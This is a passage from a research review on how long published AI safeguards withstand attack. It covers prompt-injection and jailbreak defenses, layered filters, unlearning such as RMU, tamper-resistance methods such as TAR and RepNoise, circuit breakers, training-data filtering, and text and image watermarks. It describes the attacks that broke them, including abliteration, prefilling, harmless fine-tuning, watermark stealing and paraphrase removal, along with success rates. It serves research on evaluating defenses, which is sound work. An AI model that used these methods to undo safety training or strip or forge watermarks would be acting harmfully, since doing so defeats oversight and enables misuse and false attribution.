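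By October 2025, the list of defenses that had withstood attack had hardly changed. Nasr and colleagues wrote that month that adversarial training had given meaningful robustness only when developers optimized the attacks during training, as Madry's team did, and only against the kinds of attack used in training.

### Twelve defenses for language models

Nasr and colleagues carried out the closest equivalent of these studies for language models, attacking twelve defenses chosen to cover a wide range of techniques. Some were meant to stop jailbreaks and others to stop prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that the model reads for someone else. For example, a web page that an assistant is asked to summarize might contain an instruction to forward the user's private email. For most of the twelve defenses, the developers had reported attack success rates near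 zero.

The defenses fell into four groups:

- Prompting defenses add text to the model's prompt. Spotlighting marks the passages the model should trust, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material. Standard attacks succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, and the new attacks more than 95% of the time. RPO, which adds an automatically optimized prompt to prevent jailbreaks, failed against 98% of attacks.
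- Training defenses teach the model to resist examples of attacks. The success rate against MetaSecAlign rose from 2% to 96%. StruQ failed in every case tested, as did Circuit Breakers, a representation-level safeguard against jailbreaks.
- Filtering defenses use a separate detector to screen what goes into or comes out of the model. Attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor, and 71% of the time against PIGuard.
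- Secret-knowledge defenses rely on a hidden test. Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a secret phrase while ignoring the incoming text, and treats a failure to do so as a sign of an attack. Attackers evaded it and got the model to do a different task with over 80% accuracy, about what they could expect with no defense. MELON runs the model a second time without the user's request and checks whether it takes the same actions. Attackers beat it 76% of the time without knowing how it worked and 95% of the time when they knew.

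The two figures for MELON are a rare measurement of how much knowing about a defense helps an attacker. An attacker who knew nothing about MELON succeeded less often, but still about three times in four.

The developers of these defenses had mostly tested them with fixed lists of old attack prompts, or with general-purpose attack software that they ran with little computing power and did not adapt. Nasr and colleagues considered this worse than the practice in image research a decade earlier. For each defense, they picked the existing attack method that seemed most likely to work, adjusted it and gave it plenty of computing power.

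They also held an online contest with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. The contest had 40 challenges, each combining a model, a task and in many cases a defense, and participants beat all 40. On a selected subset, an automated search succeeded 69% of the time, compared with 100% for the participants as a group. This comparison somewhat favors the participants, because a challenge counted as beaten if any one of them solved it. But anyone who releases a safeguard to the public has to expect many attackers, so the group's result is more relevant to a release.

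Nasr and colleagues warn that their attack success rates are not necessarily comparable across defenses, because they mostly used each developer's own test. An attack on StruQ succeeded if the model printed a particular phrase, while an attack on MetaSecAlign had to make an AI agent carry out an unauthorized action, and one on RPO had to obtain a harmful answer. The success rates of 71% against PIGuard and 98% against RPO are therefore weak evidence that PIGuard is stronger. They also did not try to measure how hard each defense was to break, so a forecaster can use their results to record that a defense failed but not to rank it.

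### Layered defenses

Companies that put filters around a hosted model hope that if an attack gets past one layer, another will stop it. In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2026) tested this on a system they built from a request filter, an open-weight language model and an answer filter. Their best version stopped every conventional attack they tried on a set of plainly dangerous requests, including one that persuasively reworded each request up to 40 times.

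They then looked for a way past each layer of the system in turn and combined the results into one prompt, which succeeded on 71% of the requests. When they developed the attack on a different system and used it on the target without any feedback, it succeeded on 33%. The original 0% came from attacks that were not designed for several layers.

McKenzie and colleagues favored the defense by letting the filters block 15% of harmless requests, which would be far too many for most products. But the attacker could see which layer had blocked each attempt. A company can hide this information, although the interface of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 revealed it at the time. The filters and model were also small, and the researchers were attacking a system they had designed. The 71% is therefore a poor estimate of how often commercial systems would fail.

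Researchers had run a similar test on image classifiers almost a decade earlier. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) reports that several combinations of weak defenses, including some whose parts seemed to complement one another, were not much harder to beat than their individual parts. Layers help most when they fail for different reasons. An attacker who designs one input to get past every layer is looking for a weakness they share or a way to exploit several weaknesses at once.

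### How long the broken defenses lasted

The three image studies that each attacked many defenses and the study by Nasr and colleagues covered 44 defenses, of which 42 failed at least partly. But only the ICLR study tried to cover every defense in a group. The others chose defenses because they were early or varied, and teams known for breaking defenses may also avoid those they expect to hold.

The next table gives the number of months from publication to break for ten defenses whose dates are reasonably clear. It lists the 2017 detectors by lead developer because most never had names. Each figure is the difference between two calendar months, so it may be off by almost a month.

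| Defense | Published | Earliest break found | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | November 2015 | July 2016 | 8 |
| Li's filter-statistics detector | December 2016 | May 2017 | 5 |
| Metzen's inner-layer detector | February 2017 | May 2017 | 3 |
| Grosse's retraining with an "adversarial" label | February 2017 | May 2017 | 3 |
| Feinman's density detector | March 2017 | May 2017 | 2 |
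| Bhagoji's dimensionality reduction | April 2017 | May 2017 | 1 |
| Gong's two-way detector | April 2017 | May 2017 | 1 |
| StruQ | February 2024 | October 2025 | 20 |
| Spotlighting | March 2024 | October 2025 | 19 |
| MetaSecAlign | July 2025 | October 2025 | 3 |

The median lifetime in the table is 3 months, but the table lists only broken defenses, so this is not the lifetime of a typical defense. The table omits Madry's adversarial training, for example, because nobody has disproved its original claim. A survival estimate would have to include unbroken defenses as censored observations.

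Each defense's lifetime is measured here from publication because that date is available for every defense. This distorts the detectors' lifetimes less than it might seem, since Carlini and Wagner could rebuild the detectors from the published descriptions without waiting for the code.

The dates of the breaks are less reliable. Nasr and colleagues may not have been the first to break StruQ or Spotlighting, in which case the true intervals are shorter than 20 and 19 months. There was an earlier break for one of the image defenses from 2020, a detector called The Odds are Odd. Tramèr and colleagues broke it in February of that year, but they credit another team with publishing a very similar attack in July 2019.

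The intervals also depend heavily on when the attackers chose to publish. Six of the detectors appeared over five months and were all broken in the same paper. Li's lasted five months and Gong's lasted one only because Li's came out earlier, so the difference doesn't show that Li's was stronger. The same is true of StruQ and MetaSecAlign. The ten rows contain only three different attack dates, so a forecaster who treated them as ten independent lifetimes would trust the median far too much.

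## Collecting the record for unlearning, tamper resistance and representation-level safeguards

Safeguards trained into a language model's weights have a shorter public record than image-classifier defenses. Four of the best-known methods appeared between March and August 2024, and outsiders had challenged all four by the end of that year.

Much of the debate about these methods is over whether they remove a dangerous ability or only hide it. An attacker has to teach a removed ability to the model again, which takes suitable data and some expertise, but only has to get the model to use an ability that is still in its weights. A safeguard that only hides an ability is therefore less likely to last, even if the first few attacks fail to find the ability.

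### Unlearning

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, introduced a leading method for unlearning dangerous knowledge in March 2024. They first called it CUT, and a revised version became known as Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU). The training uses two copies of a model, one frozen and one that changes. Both copies read the same texts, and the training compares the numbers that they produce at one chosen layer. If h stands for the changing copy's numbers and h₀ for the frozen copy's, the training tries to minimize

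‖h(dangerous text) − c·u‖² + α · ‖h(harmless text) − h₀(harmless text)‖²

The double bars denote the distance between two lists of numbers. The first term pushes the model's activity on dangerous text toward an arbitrary target. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) describes the revised version, in which u is a random direction and c sets how far along it the target lies. The second term keeps activity on other text close to the original, and α sets the weight of this term. After training, a question about enhanced pathogens produces numbers that the later layers cannot use, while a question about cooking produces nearly the same numbers as before.

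Li and colleagues reported that CUT lowered one model's score on the WMDP biology questions from 65.5% to 29.3%, where guessing would score 25%. The model's score on a broad test of general knowledge fell by only 1.5 points, although it lost much of its knowledge of ordinary virology. To look for hidden knowledge, they trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activity, and it did only slightly better than guessing. An automated attack that searches for a jailbreaking string of text failed after 2,500 steps and more than seven hours, whereas it had succeeded against the original model in under 50 steps. But the researchers ran that attack on just two questions, one in biology and one in cybersecurity.

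RMU's developers concluded that the method did more than hide information superficially. They assumed an attacker who could prompt a hosted model but could not see or change its weights. RMU failed under those conditions in August 2024, five months after publication. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) cites a study from that month in which people used jailbreaks they wrote themselves to recover harmful information from an RMU model that had withstood many automated attacks.

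In September 2024, Łucki, Wei and colleagues attacked the published RMU model with full access to its weights (*An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*). For comparison, they also trained the same original model only to refuse questions on the same dangerous subjects. The table gives the share of WMDP biology questions that each model got right. The original model scored 64.4%.

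| Attack | RMU | Refusal training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.9% | 27.9% |
| Fine-tuning on 10 harmless examples | 61.6% | 57.0% |
| Fine-tuning on 5 hazardous examples | 62.4% | 57.3% |
| Canceling part of the internal activity | 64.7% | 50.7% |
| Deleting a small share of the weights | 54.0% | 50.4% |
| Adding an optimized string before the question | 53.9% | 49.0% |

The ten harmless examples came from the retain set, the material that unlearning is supposed to leave alone. They could not have taught the model the answers to the test, yet they restored 92% of the points that RMU had removed. The same attack restored 80% of what refusal training had removed. On this test, unlearning was easier to undo than refusal training, although it was supposed to be the deeper change.

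The optimized string also shows how RMU works. An RMU model seems to detect a dangerous subject and then fill its activations with noise. Łucki and colleagues searched for text that would keep the model from detecting the subject, and with it the model could again answer many of the questions. Earlier researchers missed this because they used the standard version of the search, which was not designed for RMU.

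RMU's developers had not claimed that it would withstand attackers with access to the weights, and they had found that fine-tuning on the forget set could restore the knowledge. The September attacks therefore fall outside the conditions of the original claim. They still matter to anyone who wants to use RMU on an open-weight model, and they contradict the conclusion that RMU did more than hide the knowledge superficially.

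### Testing whether knowledge is hidden or gone

If fine-tuning restores a model's answers after unlearning, the attacker may have taught the model those answers. Deeb and Roger designed a test in October 2024 to rule this out. They collected facts that nobody could work out from one another, such as the years of unconnected historical events, and had a model unlearn all of them. They then fine-tuned the model on four fifths of the facts and tested it on the remaining fifth. Since the fine-tuning contained no information about the tested facts, any that the model got right must have remained in its weights after unlearning.

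The test follows from a strict definition of removal. Suppose one model learns that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948, which is correct, while another learns that it was founded in 1949, and both then unlearn the date. Under this definition, unlearning has removed the date only if the final weights give no clue as to which date each model learned. In information-theoretic terms, the mutual information between the weights and the answer must be zero.

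Deeb and Roger applied the test to RMU and two simpler methods, one that trains the model to make the correct text less likely and one that trains it on wrong answers. They measured the attack's success by dividing the attacked model's accuracy by the accuracy of the original model after the same fine-tuning. For knowledge from the model's original training, the result was at least 88% for every method, provided the unlearning had done little damage to the model's other abilities. Even much harsher unlearning, which ruined the model for other purposes, often failed to remove the facts.

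These ratios are less extreme than they look, because guessing alone gets some answers right. If the original model scores 65% on four-option questions, guessing would score 25%, a ratio of 38%. A ratio of 88% would mean a score of about 57%, roughly four fifths of the way from guessing to the original score. Each test also had only 157 questions, with a reported uncertainty of up to 5.5 percentage points after two runs.

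The result was different for facts the researchers had recently taught the model. They fine-tuned a model on random birthdays for invented people, then had it unlearn them. The two simpler methods now gave ratios below 35%, about what guessing would produce, while RMU's ratio remained high. Developers often test unlearning on invented facts because these are easy to control, but such facts may be much easier to remove than what a model learned in its original training.

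The test can prove that knowledge is hidden but not that it is gone, because a model might hide each fact separately, so that uncovering some would not help uncover the rest. The test also needs facts that are independent of one another, so it is unsuitable for skills such as programming.

### RepNoise and TAR

RepNoise appeared in May 2024. It trains the model to push its activity on harmful questions toward noise, which should leave no usable pattern for an attacker to build on by fine-tuning. The training also makes harmful answers less likely and tries to keep the model safe and useful.

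The developers tested RepNoise with a few learning rates, which set how far the weights move at each step of fine-tuning. They acknowledged that a high learning rate could defeat it. Qi and colleagues broke it in December without going beyond the published rates. At two of those rates, the worst of five runs, each with the training data shuffled differently, left the model almost as harmful as one without the defense. Replacing the developers' own training program with a widely used one made the attack more reliable.

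Fine-tuning the RepNoise model on just 100 harmless questions and answers also restored much of its tendency to answer harmful questions. Those examples could hardly have put back the information that RepNoise training was supposed to remove, so it was probably still in the model.

TAR followed in August 2024, in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. After the initial unlearning, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues attack a copy of the model with 64 steps of fine-tuning, then correct the model's own weights. They do this 750 times. Each correction is meant to make the attacked copy less confident when it predicts the next word of dangerous text, while keeping the model's behavior on harmless text close to what it was.

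Calculating exactly how each weight affects the outcome of a 64-step attack would take a great deal of computation. TAR therefore treats the attack as a fixed shift in the weights and calculates the correction at the shifted position. Its success also depended on what the developers measured after each attack. When they tried to make the attacker's training go badly, the model learned to disrupt the first few steps, and the attack soon recovered. Making the attacked copy's predictions as uncertain as possible seemed to block the attack throughout.

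The first version of the paper claimed resistance to up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning after tests against 28 attacks. A later version, which cites Qi and colleagues, reports 26 attacks and claims resistance to "hundreds of steps." An undefended model in those tests scored 70.5% on the WMDP biology questions. A model with TAR scored 28.1% before the attacks and averaged 35.2% after them, while an RMU model rose to 64.9%. Most of the 26 attacks were variations on ordinary fine-tuning, with different data, learning rates and numbers of examples per step.

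Tamirisa and colleagues themselves reported several weaknesses in TAR. It was less reliable against learning rates unlike those in its training and against parameter-efficient fine-tuning, a popular technique that needs little compute because it adjusts only a small set of added weights. The defense also lowered the model's scores on tests of harmless knowledge by an average of 10.6 points.

An average over many attacks is a poor summary of these results because an attacker would use one that works. Qi and colleagues point out that the parameter-efficient technique largely defeated TAR but accounted for only 2 of the original 28 attacks. If 26 attacks left a model's score at 28% and the other two raised it to 65%, the average would be 30.6%, which would make the safeguard look successful.

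Qi and colleagues then reran three of the full fine-tuning attacks that TAR had reportedly resisted. According to the developers, two had achieved nothing and one had raised the biology score to about 45%. Across five random orderings of the data, the best run of each attack exceeded 60%. The researchers found that the results varied so much because the TAR model's gradients became enormous in the first few steps of fine-tuning, and the resulting changes to the weights often wrecked the model before it could relearn anything. An attack that began more gently avoided this and succeeded consistently. TAR's developers had chosen their measure to keep the defence from relying on the first few steps, but the released model still appeared to rely on them.

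Fine-tuning on the retain set, which contains no weapons-related biology, also restored most of the lost score. TAR's first released model had lost less knowledge than it seemed. When Qi and colleagues put the test questions into the model's usual chat format and read its full answers, its score rose from about 25% to more than 45% without any fine-tuning.

The developers corrected a mistake in their training data and released a second model without that problem in October 2024. But the new model often gave nonsensical answers to harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?", and it scored 4.8% on a test of school mathematics, compared with 74.4% for the undefended model. A safeguard that damages a model this badly may look durable because the model has little capability left for an attacker to recover.

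### Larger retests in 2026

Hossain, Kowal and colleagues published *TamperBench*, a shared test for tamper resistance, in February 2026. They subjected each of 21 open-weight models to nine kinds of tampering, usually trying 40 combinations of settings per attack. They scored each answer to a harmful request from 0 to 1 according to how willing, specific and convincing it was. An attack counted only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a general knowledge test, since a compliant model that has lost its knowledge is of little use to an attacker.

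Each of the 21 models scored above 0.74 under at least one attack. Five of them were versions of the same Llama model with published defenses, including TAR and circuit breakers. TAR did best of the five, lowering the worst-case score by 0.12 compared with the undefended model. But before any attack, the TAR model scored only 18% on the knowledge test, while the undefended model scored about 45%.

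Hossain and colleagues also rebuilt seven defenses from their published descriptions and applied each to three models. None withstood the full set of attacks. Some helped against a much weaker attack, limited to 64 training steps on data that was only 2% harmful. After the researchers tuned a defense called Booster for this case, it cut one model's score after the attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Such a defense could help when a customer damages a model's safety training by accident, even if it would not stop a deliberate attacker.

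The tests measured whether models would answer harmful requests, so they provide little evidence about methods meant to leave a model without knowledge of a subject. They do support an observation by Casper and colleagues, repeated by Hossain and colleagues. Developers of tamper-resistant models often report that their defenses survive thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, but the best have survived several hundred in tests by outsiders.

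*One Step to the Side* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, May 2026) looked for a common reason for these failures. It surveyed fifteen defenses against hostile fine-tuning and sorted them into two strategies. Twelve, including RepNoise and TAR, use anchoring, which tries to keep the attacker's training from making progress. The other three use self-destruction, which lets the attacker train the model to be harmful but makes it lose its ordinary abilities in the process.

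They argue that both strategies share a weakness. Each defense protects only the weights close to the released model, or the path it expects an attacker's training to follow, and assumes the attacker trains only for harmful answers. Real attackers also want a capable model, and training for both goals at once can follow a different path that avoids the defense.

Zloczower and colleagues attacked only six of the fifteen defenses: Booster, CTRAP, SDD, Unlearn-Smooth, VAA and Vaccine. The share of harmful answers rose by 20 to 74 percentage points, depending on the defense and the model, while ordinary abilities mostly held steady. One attack took about an hour on a single processor. The researchers write that the same family of attacks also covers RepNoise, TAR and SEAM, a self-destructing defense, but they report no results for these three. The six did not include either of the surveyed defenses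 that simulate a long fine-tuning attack during training, as TAR does.

Their results are also stronger evidence that the six defenses failed than that they share a weakness. They first attacked each defense with the settings from its own paper, though on different data. Three of the six, VAA, SDD and Unlearn-Smooth, failed badly at that stage, so breaking them did not require a new kind of attack. CTRAP held up well under its published settings, with increases of less than 8 points, but the increases were 23 to 38 points under the new attack. CTRAP's published attack used 500 examples, a tenth of them harmful, while the new one used 10,000 harmful and 10,000 harmless examples. The larger amount of harmful data may explain part of the difference.

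Attackers may not need fine-tuning. In the same month, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) tried two older techniques, abliteration and prefilling, on models they had protected with TAR and SEAM (*Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*). Abliteration edits the weights to cancel a pattern of internal activity associated with refusing. Prefilling supplies the first few words of a cooperative answer and lets the model continue.

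Prefilling achieved little on the larger models, but abliteration was very effective against SEAM, raising the attack success rate from 2% to 73% on one set of harmful requests. TAR was less vulnerable, with the rate rising from 5% to 26% on the same requests and from 4% to 62% on another set. These figures count a request as answered if any of 96 variations of the edit worked. The ten most promising variations alone achieved 85% of the full rate on average. The results for TAR are uncertain because the paper gives the attack success rate on a third set of requests as 33% in one place and 77% in another.

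Abliteration involves no fine-tuning, so these attacks fall outside the claims made for TAR and SEAM. But abliteration takes less compute than fine-tuning, so an attacker would probably try it first.

### Circuit breakers

Circuit breakers are the best-known representation-level safeguard against jailbreaks. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (June 2024) describes a training method called representation rerouting. Like RMU, it compares the model being trained with a frozen copy. On harmful material, it pushes the model's internal activity to be at right angles to the frozen copy's, so that the two have no direction in common. On ordinary material and refusals, it keeps the activity the same. A model that starts to write a harmful answer should then become incoherent, whatever the prompt.

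Measurements of the model's activity confirmed that the training had this effect, even when the researchers supplied the beginning of a harmful answer. The activity also became much stronger in such cases, so software could detect when a circuit breaker had activated. An attacker might still find a prompt that leaves the harmful activity in a form the training did not cover.

The developers claimed high robustness even against an unusually powerful attack, in which someone with the weights skips the words of a prompt and directly chooses the numbers that represent them. This allows inputs that no written prompt could produce. In July 2024, one month after the claim was published, *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (2024) reported that it "may be overestimated."

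A company using circuit breakers on a hosted model could reasonably ignore that result, since its users can send only text. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* reported a more direct problem in August 2024. The human testers who got past RMU also attacked circuit breakers by building up to a harmful request over several messages, and they succeeded far more often than the automated attacks that developers had been using. The fully successful attack by Nasr and colleagues followed in October 2025.

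Circuit breakers offer no protection against fine-tuning. Tamirisa and colleagues fine-tuned a model that had circuit breakers in five different ways and then tried to jailbreak it. They succeeded 85% of the time on average, compared with 73% for the same model with only its ordinary refusal training.

### Leaving dangerous material out of training

Filtering the training data is the strongest candidate for an exception to this record. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, August 2025) describes language models of 6.9 billion parameters trained from scratch on data filtered to remove documents related to biological threats. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of text about such threats. The paper reports that this is more than ten times what earlier safeguards could withstand, and that the models lost no unrelated abilities.

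Deeb and Roger's experiment with invented birthdays gives an independent reason to take the result seriously. As a check on their method, they took a model that had never been trained on the birthdays, fine-tuned it on four fifths of them, and tested it on the rest. Its best score was 31.2%, not far above guessing. Fine-tuning on some facts did not bring out others the model had never learned. An attacker facing a well-filtered model therefore has to supply the missing knowledge, and harmless examples like those that undid RMU and RepNoise should be useless.

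However, supplying the knowledge may not be hard. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use dangerous information in the prompt, such as text retrieved by a search tool. The filtering removed the models' knowledge of the subject but not their ability to read and reason about a document. A filtered model may be nearly as useful as any other to an attacker who already has the right papers and wants help understanding them.

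Filtering is also hard to do completely. Łucki and colleagues consider it nearly impossible to find every dangerous document in enormous training datasets, and Deeb and Roger call repeating the original training on filtered data impractical. But O'Brien and colleagues showed that filtering can be done for one subject in a fairly small model. A developer that finds a gap in its filter after training must start training again or fall back on unlearning. Filtering also works best on specialized facts. A model may be able to use the general science that remains to work out some of what the filter removed, and removing that science too would make the model much less useful.

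The large retests of 2026 did not test filtering. Hossain and colleagues mention safeguards based on ignorance but left them out of their experiments. Zloczower and colleagues attacked six defenses, none of which relies on filtering. They write that leaving harmful material out of training is costly and open to relearning, but the three works they cite for this are mainly about other defenses. The figure of 10,000 steps therefore comes from the people who built the models, as TAR's original figure did.

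### Months to the first break

The next table gives the time from publication to the earliest break reported in the studies above. Its last column compares the attack with what the safeguard's developers had claimed or tested.

| Safeguard | Published | Earliest break found | Months | Relation to the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers | June 2024 | July 2024 | 1 | Within it |
| TAR | August 2024 | December 2024 | 4 | Within it |
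| RMU | March 2024 | August 2024 | 5 | Within it |
| RepNoise | May 2024 | December 2024 | 7 | Within it |
| VAA | June 2025 | May 2026 | 11 | Published settings, different data |
| CTRAP | May 2025 | May 2026 | 12 | Far more harmful data than in its own test |
| SEAM | May 2025 | May 2026 | 12 | Outside it, because the attack used no fine-tuning |
| Filtered training data | August 2025 | None in these studies | Unbroken | Not attacked in the 2026 retests |

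Some of these dates could reasonably be earlier. TAR's own developers reported that parameter-efficient fine-tuning succeeded against it, so a strict forecaster might say that TAR was broken on publication. Its second model lasted two months at most. RepNoise also failed in tests by Tamirisa and colleagues and by Deeb and Roger, whose papers first appeared in August and October 2024. But both teams later revised their papers and may have added the RepNoise results then.

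The table would change more if we read the claims strictly and counted only attacks within the developers' own conditions. SEAM would then be a censored observation, unbroken after 12 months, and CTRAP arguably would be too. Both are failures if any attack that restores the harmful behavior counts.

The three defenses from 2025 lasted longer than the four from 2024, but this is poor evidence that defenses are improving. VAA failed under roughly its own published settings, so someone could probably have broken it in its first month.

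## Collecting the record for watermarks

A watermark fails when the test for it gives the wrong result, so the record of breaks depends on how the test works. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, January 2023) introduced the split-vocabulary design for text and called the favored half of the words at each point the "green list." In the version with a secret key, each list depends on the key and on the word or words just before that point, so anyone with the key can rebuild the lists later.

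### The detection test

Suppose 130 of the 200 words in a text are green. Text written without the key should contain about 100, and chance makes that count vary with a standard deviation of √(200 × ½ × ½), or about 7.07. The standard score, z, is the number of standard deviations between the actual count and the expected one:

z = (130 − 100) / 7.07 ≈ 4.24

Fewer than one unmarked text in 50,000 would score this high by chance. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest flagging texts that score above 4. A 200-word text needs at least 129 green words to pass that threshold, and about 3 unmarked texts in 100,000 would do so by chance. In a trial on about 500 watermarked texts of this length, which averaged 159.5 green words, the test caught 98.4%.

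The odds against a human author depend on how common marked text is as well as on the score, so a score of 4.24 does not by itself put them at 50,000 to one. If a university tests 100,000 unmarked essays and 3 marked ones, it should expect about six flags, half of them wrong.

Short texts give weak evidence of a watermark. If 65% of the words are green, an 800-word text scores 8.5, but a 50-word text scores only 2.1, and about one in 60 unmarked texts would score at least that high.

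### Removal and forgery

An attacker can remove a watermark so that AI-generated text passes as human-written, as a student might do to hide their use of a chatbot. An attacker can also forge a watermark so that other text appears to come from the marked model, for example to blame a company for a threat or a lie that its model never produced.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues claimed that nobody could remove their watermark without changing a significant share of the words. Suppose 160 of 200 words are green and an attacker who doesn't know the lists replaces words at random. Each replacement has an even chance of being green. If the lists depend on one preceding word, the word after each replacement also has an even chance. Replacing about a third of the words brings the expected number of green words below 129. In a 1,000-word text with the same share of green words, the attacker has to replace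 more than half.

A second language model can make that many changes quickly. Kirchenbauer and colleagues tested automated paraphrasing in their first paper, and Krishna and colleagues published an outside study of it two months later, in March 2023. Zhang, Edelman and colleagues judged in *Watermarks in the Sand* (2023) that paraphrasing had mixed success against watermarks designed to survive edits, because it often left some of the original wording or made the text worse. Paraphrasing also changes a significant share of the words, so it arguably left the original claim intact, though a school that relied on the watermark to catch cheats would still have counted the watermark as broken.

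Practical forgery took longer. An attacker can send a marked model many requests and record which words follow others unusually often to work out roughly what is on the lists. Kirchenbauer and colleagues described this danger in January 2023. Jovanović, Staab and Vechev automated the attack 13 months later in *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models* (2024). For under $50, they could forge and remove leading watermarks with an average success rate of over 80%.

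Designers can make this kind of stealing harder by having each list depend on more of the preceding words, since the attacker then has far more lists to learn. But that also makes the watermark easier to remove, because if each list depends on five words, changing one word scrambles the lists for the next five. Kirchenbauer and colleagues recommended using only two or three words in the simple version of their design.

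Researchers have studied watermark forgery less than removal. *DITTO* (2025) notes that earlier work often treated forgery as a by-product of watermark stealing, and focuses on a forger who trains another model to imitate the watermarked one. *Beyond A Fixed Seal* (2026) tests a newer stealing method for both forgery and removal.

Tying a watermark to its content makes forgery harder. *SynthID-Image* (2025) describes how Google's image watermark varies with the picture, to prevent someone from copying the mark onto another picture. *On the Difficulty of Constructing a Robust and Publicly-Detectable Watermark* (2025) considers hiding a digital signature in the content. The signature would cover a summary of that content, so an attacker could not reuse it on different content, and the summary would stay the same under harmless edits. The scheme depends on finding a summarization method that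 attackers cannot manipulate.

### The 2024 contest for image watermarks

The largest public test of watermark removal was *Erasing the Invisible*, a contest at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. It opened on July 18, 2024, and the organizers later moved the deadline to November 7 (Erasing the Invisible, 2024). *A Technical Report on “Erasing the Invisible”* (Ding and colleagues, 2025) counts 2,722 submissions from 298 teams. The top five teams in each of two tracks removed the watermarks from at least 89% of the images on average while keeping image quality high.

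*First-Place Solution to NeurIPS 2024 Invisible Watermark Removal Challenge* (Shamshad, Bakr and colleagues, 2025) describes the winning entry. In one track, contestants knew the watermarking methods but not their settings, and the winners removed the mark from 96.3% of 300 images. In the other, contestants knew nothing about the methods, and the winners' removal rate was 95.7%. The tracks used different images and watermarks, so the small gap between these rates does not show how much knowing the methods helped. Teams could also check their scores up to five times a day, which a company that keeps its detector private would not let attackers do.

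The contest shows that skilled teams could remove these watermarks within four months, but not when any of them was first broken. Zhang and colleagues cite several successful attacks on image watermarks from 2023.

### A proof that attackers can remove watermarks

Zhang and colleagues asked in November 2023 whether any design could prevent removal. They call a watermark strong if an attacker with limited computing power cannot erase it without seriously reducing the quality of the content. They proved that strong watermarks are impossible under two assumptions:

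- The attacker can tell whether a changed answer is at least as good as the original.
- The attacker can make small random changes that have a fair chance of preserving quality, and a long enough series of them can lead from any good answer to any other.

The attack starts with a watermarked answer and changes a small part of it at random. The attacker keeps the new version if it is at least as good and otherwise goes back to the previous one. After enough repetitions, the answer no longer depends on the one the attacker started with.

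Neither the changes nor the quality checks involve the key, so the final answer is unrelated to it. The detector will flag such an answer no more often than unmarked content. If its false positive rate is 1%, the attack succeeds about 99% of the time. The simplest version of the theorem guarantees only half that rate, because it covers only marked answers of at least median quality, but a fuller version comes close to 99%. Making the detector more sensitive would catch more of the attacked texts, but it would also wrongly flag more work by innocent writers.

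The attacker does not have to preserve the original's meaning. A student who wants to hide that a chatbot wrote an essay can hand in any essay that would earn the same grade. The second assumption fails when a question has only one good answer, but then the model has no choice of words in which to hide a watermark.

Zhang and colleagues tried the attack on three text watermarks. For the green-list design, it cut the average score from 6.2 to 1.6, and GPT-4 rated the new texts only slightly worse. The attack also removed two image watermarks. *CLUE-MARK* (2024) separately proves that no image watermark can at once be detected reliably, raise few false alarms, stay invisible to anyone without the key, and survive every change that preserves quality.

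Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025), in *Sandcastles in the Storm*, doubted that the two assumptions hold in practice. They edited watermarked texts over 100 to 1,000 rounds, then had a language model guess which of two originals each text came from. It was right 98.8% of the time, so the edited texts still carried traces of their originals. Automated quality judges also disagreed with people fairly often. On average, the attacks removed the watermark from 26% of texts, but from only about 10% once human reviewers had ruled out the damaged ones.

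Those averages include weak attacks that a real attacker would abandon. Rewriting one sentence at a time removed one of the three watermarks from 75% of texts, and the reviewers approved 13 of the 20 they checked, which gives an adjusted success rate of 49%. Nearly all the rewritten texts still had a recognizable origin, so an attacker can remove a watermark well before the point that the proof requires. This attack can be slow and unreliable, but the results do not refute the theorem, which sets no practical limit on the number of steps.

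Unlike a list of breaks, the theorem also covers designs that nobody has invented. If attackers had removed 20 watermarks out of 20, the designer of the next one could reply that it works differently, but to answer the theorem, the designer would have to explain which assumption fails. A forecaster who is 90% sure that both assumptions hold for ordinary essays should put the chance that removal is possible at 90% or higher. A year without a reported break should lower that figure only if people attacked the watermark hard enough to cast doubt on the assumptions.

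The theorem gives no date for the first successful removal, so the remaining uncertainty is mostly about how much effort removal will take. Zhang and colleagues expect the effort to fall, because more capable models will be better at both editing and judging quality.

The proof also does not rule out what the paper calls weak watermarks, which survive only a stated set of changes, including at least copying and pasting. It covers only removal, so it does not rule out a watermark that nobody can forge.

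### SynthID-Text and Claude

Google DeepMind published SynthID-Text in 2024 and, according to Every's *How Claude's Text Watermarks Work*, has used it on text from its Gemini models since that year. *MirrorMark* (2026) describes how it picks each word by a knockout tournament. With three rounds, the software draws eight candidates for the next word from the model's usual probabilities, and the same word can appear more than once. It uses the key and the preceding words to assign each candidate a number between 0 and 1 for each round. In each round, it pairs the remaining candidates and keeps the one in each pair with the higher number for that round. The model writes the final winner.

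The detector recalculates these numbers for the words in a text. The numbers average about one half in unmarked text and more in marked text. If all eight candidates are the same word, the tournament has no effect and that word provides no evidence of a watermark.

Some tests suggest that SynthID-Text is harder to remove than earlier designs. *Vaporizer* (2026) found that removing it took heavier rewriting than removing another text watermark. Swapping or deleting individual words had little effect, while a paraphrasing model best balanced removing the mark with preserving the text. *MarkNull* (2026) tested Google's deployed image watermark on only 20 images and reports that it withstood one attack but failed badly against more advanced ones.

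In August 2026, Anthropic announced that new Claude models would watermark their text, to comply with EU law. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) identifies the method as a version of SynthID-Text and sets out its limits:

- Short texts contain too few choices of words for reliable detection.
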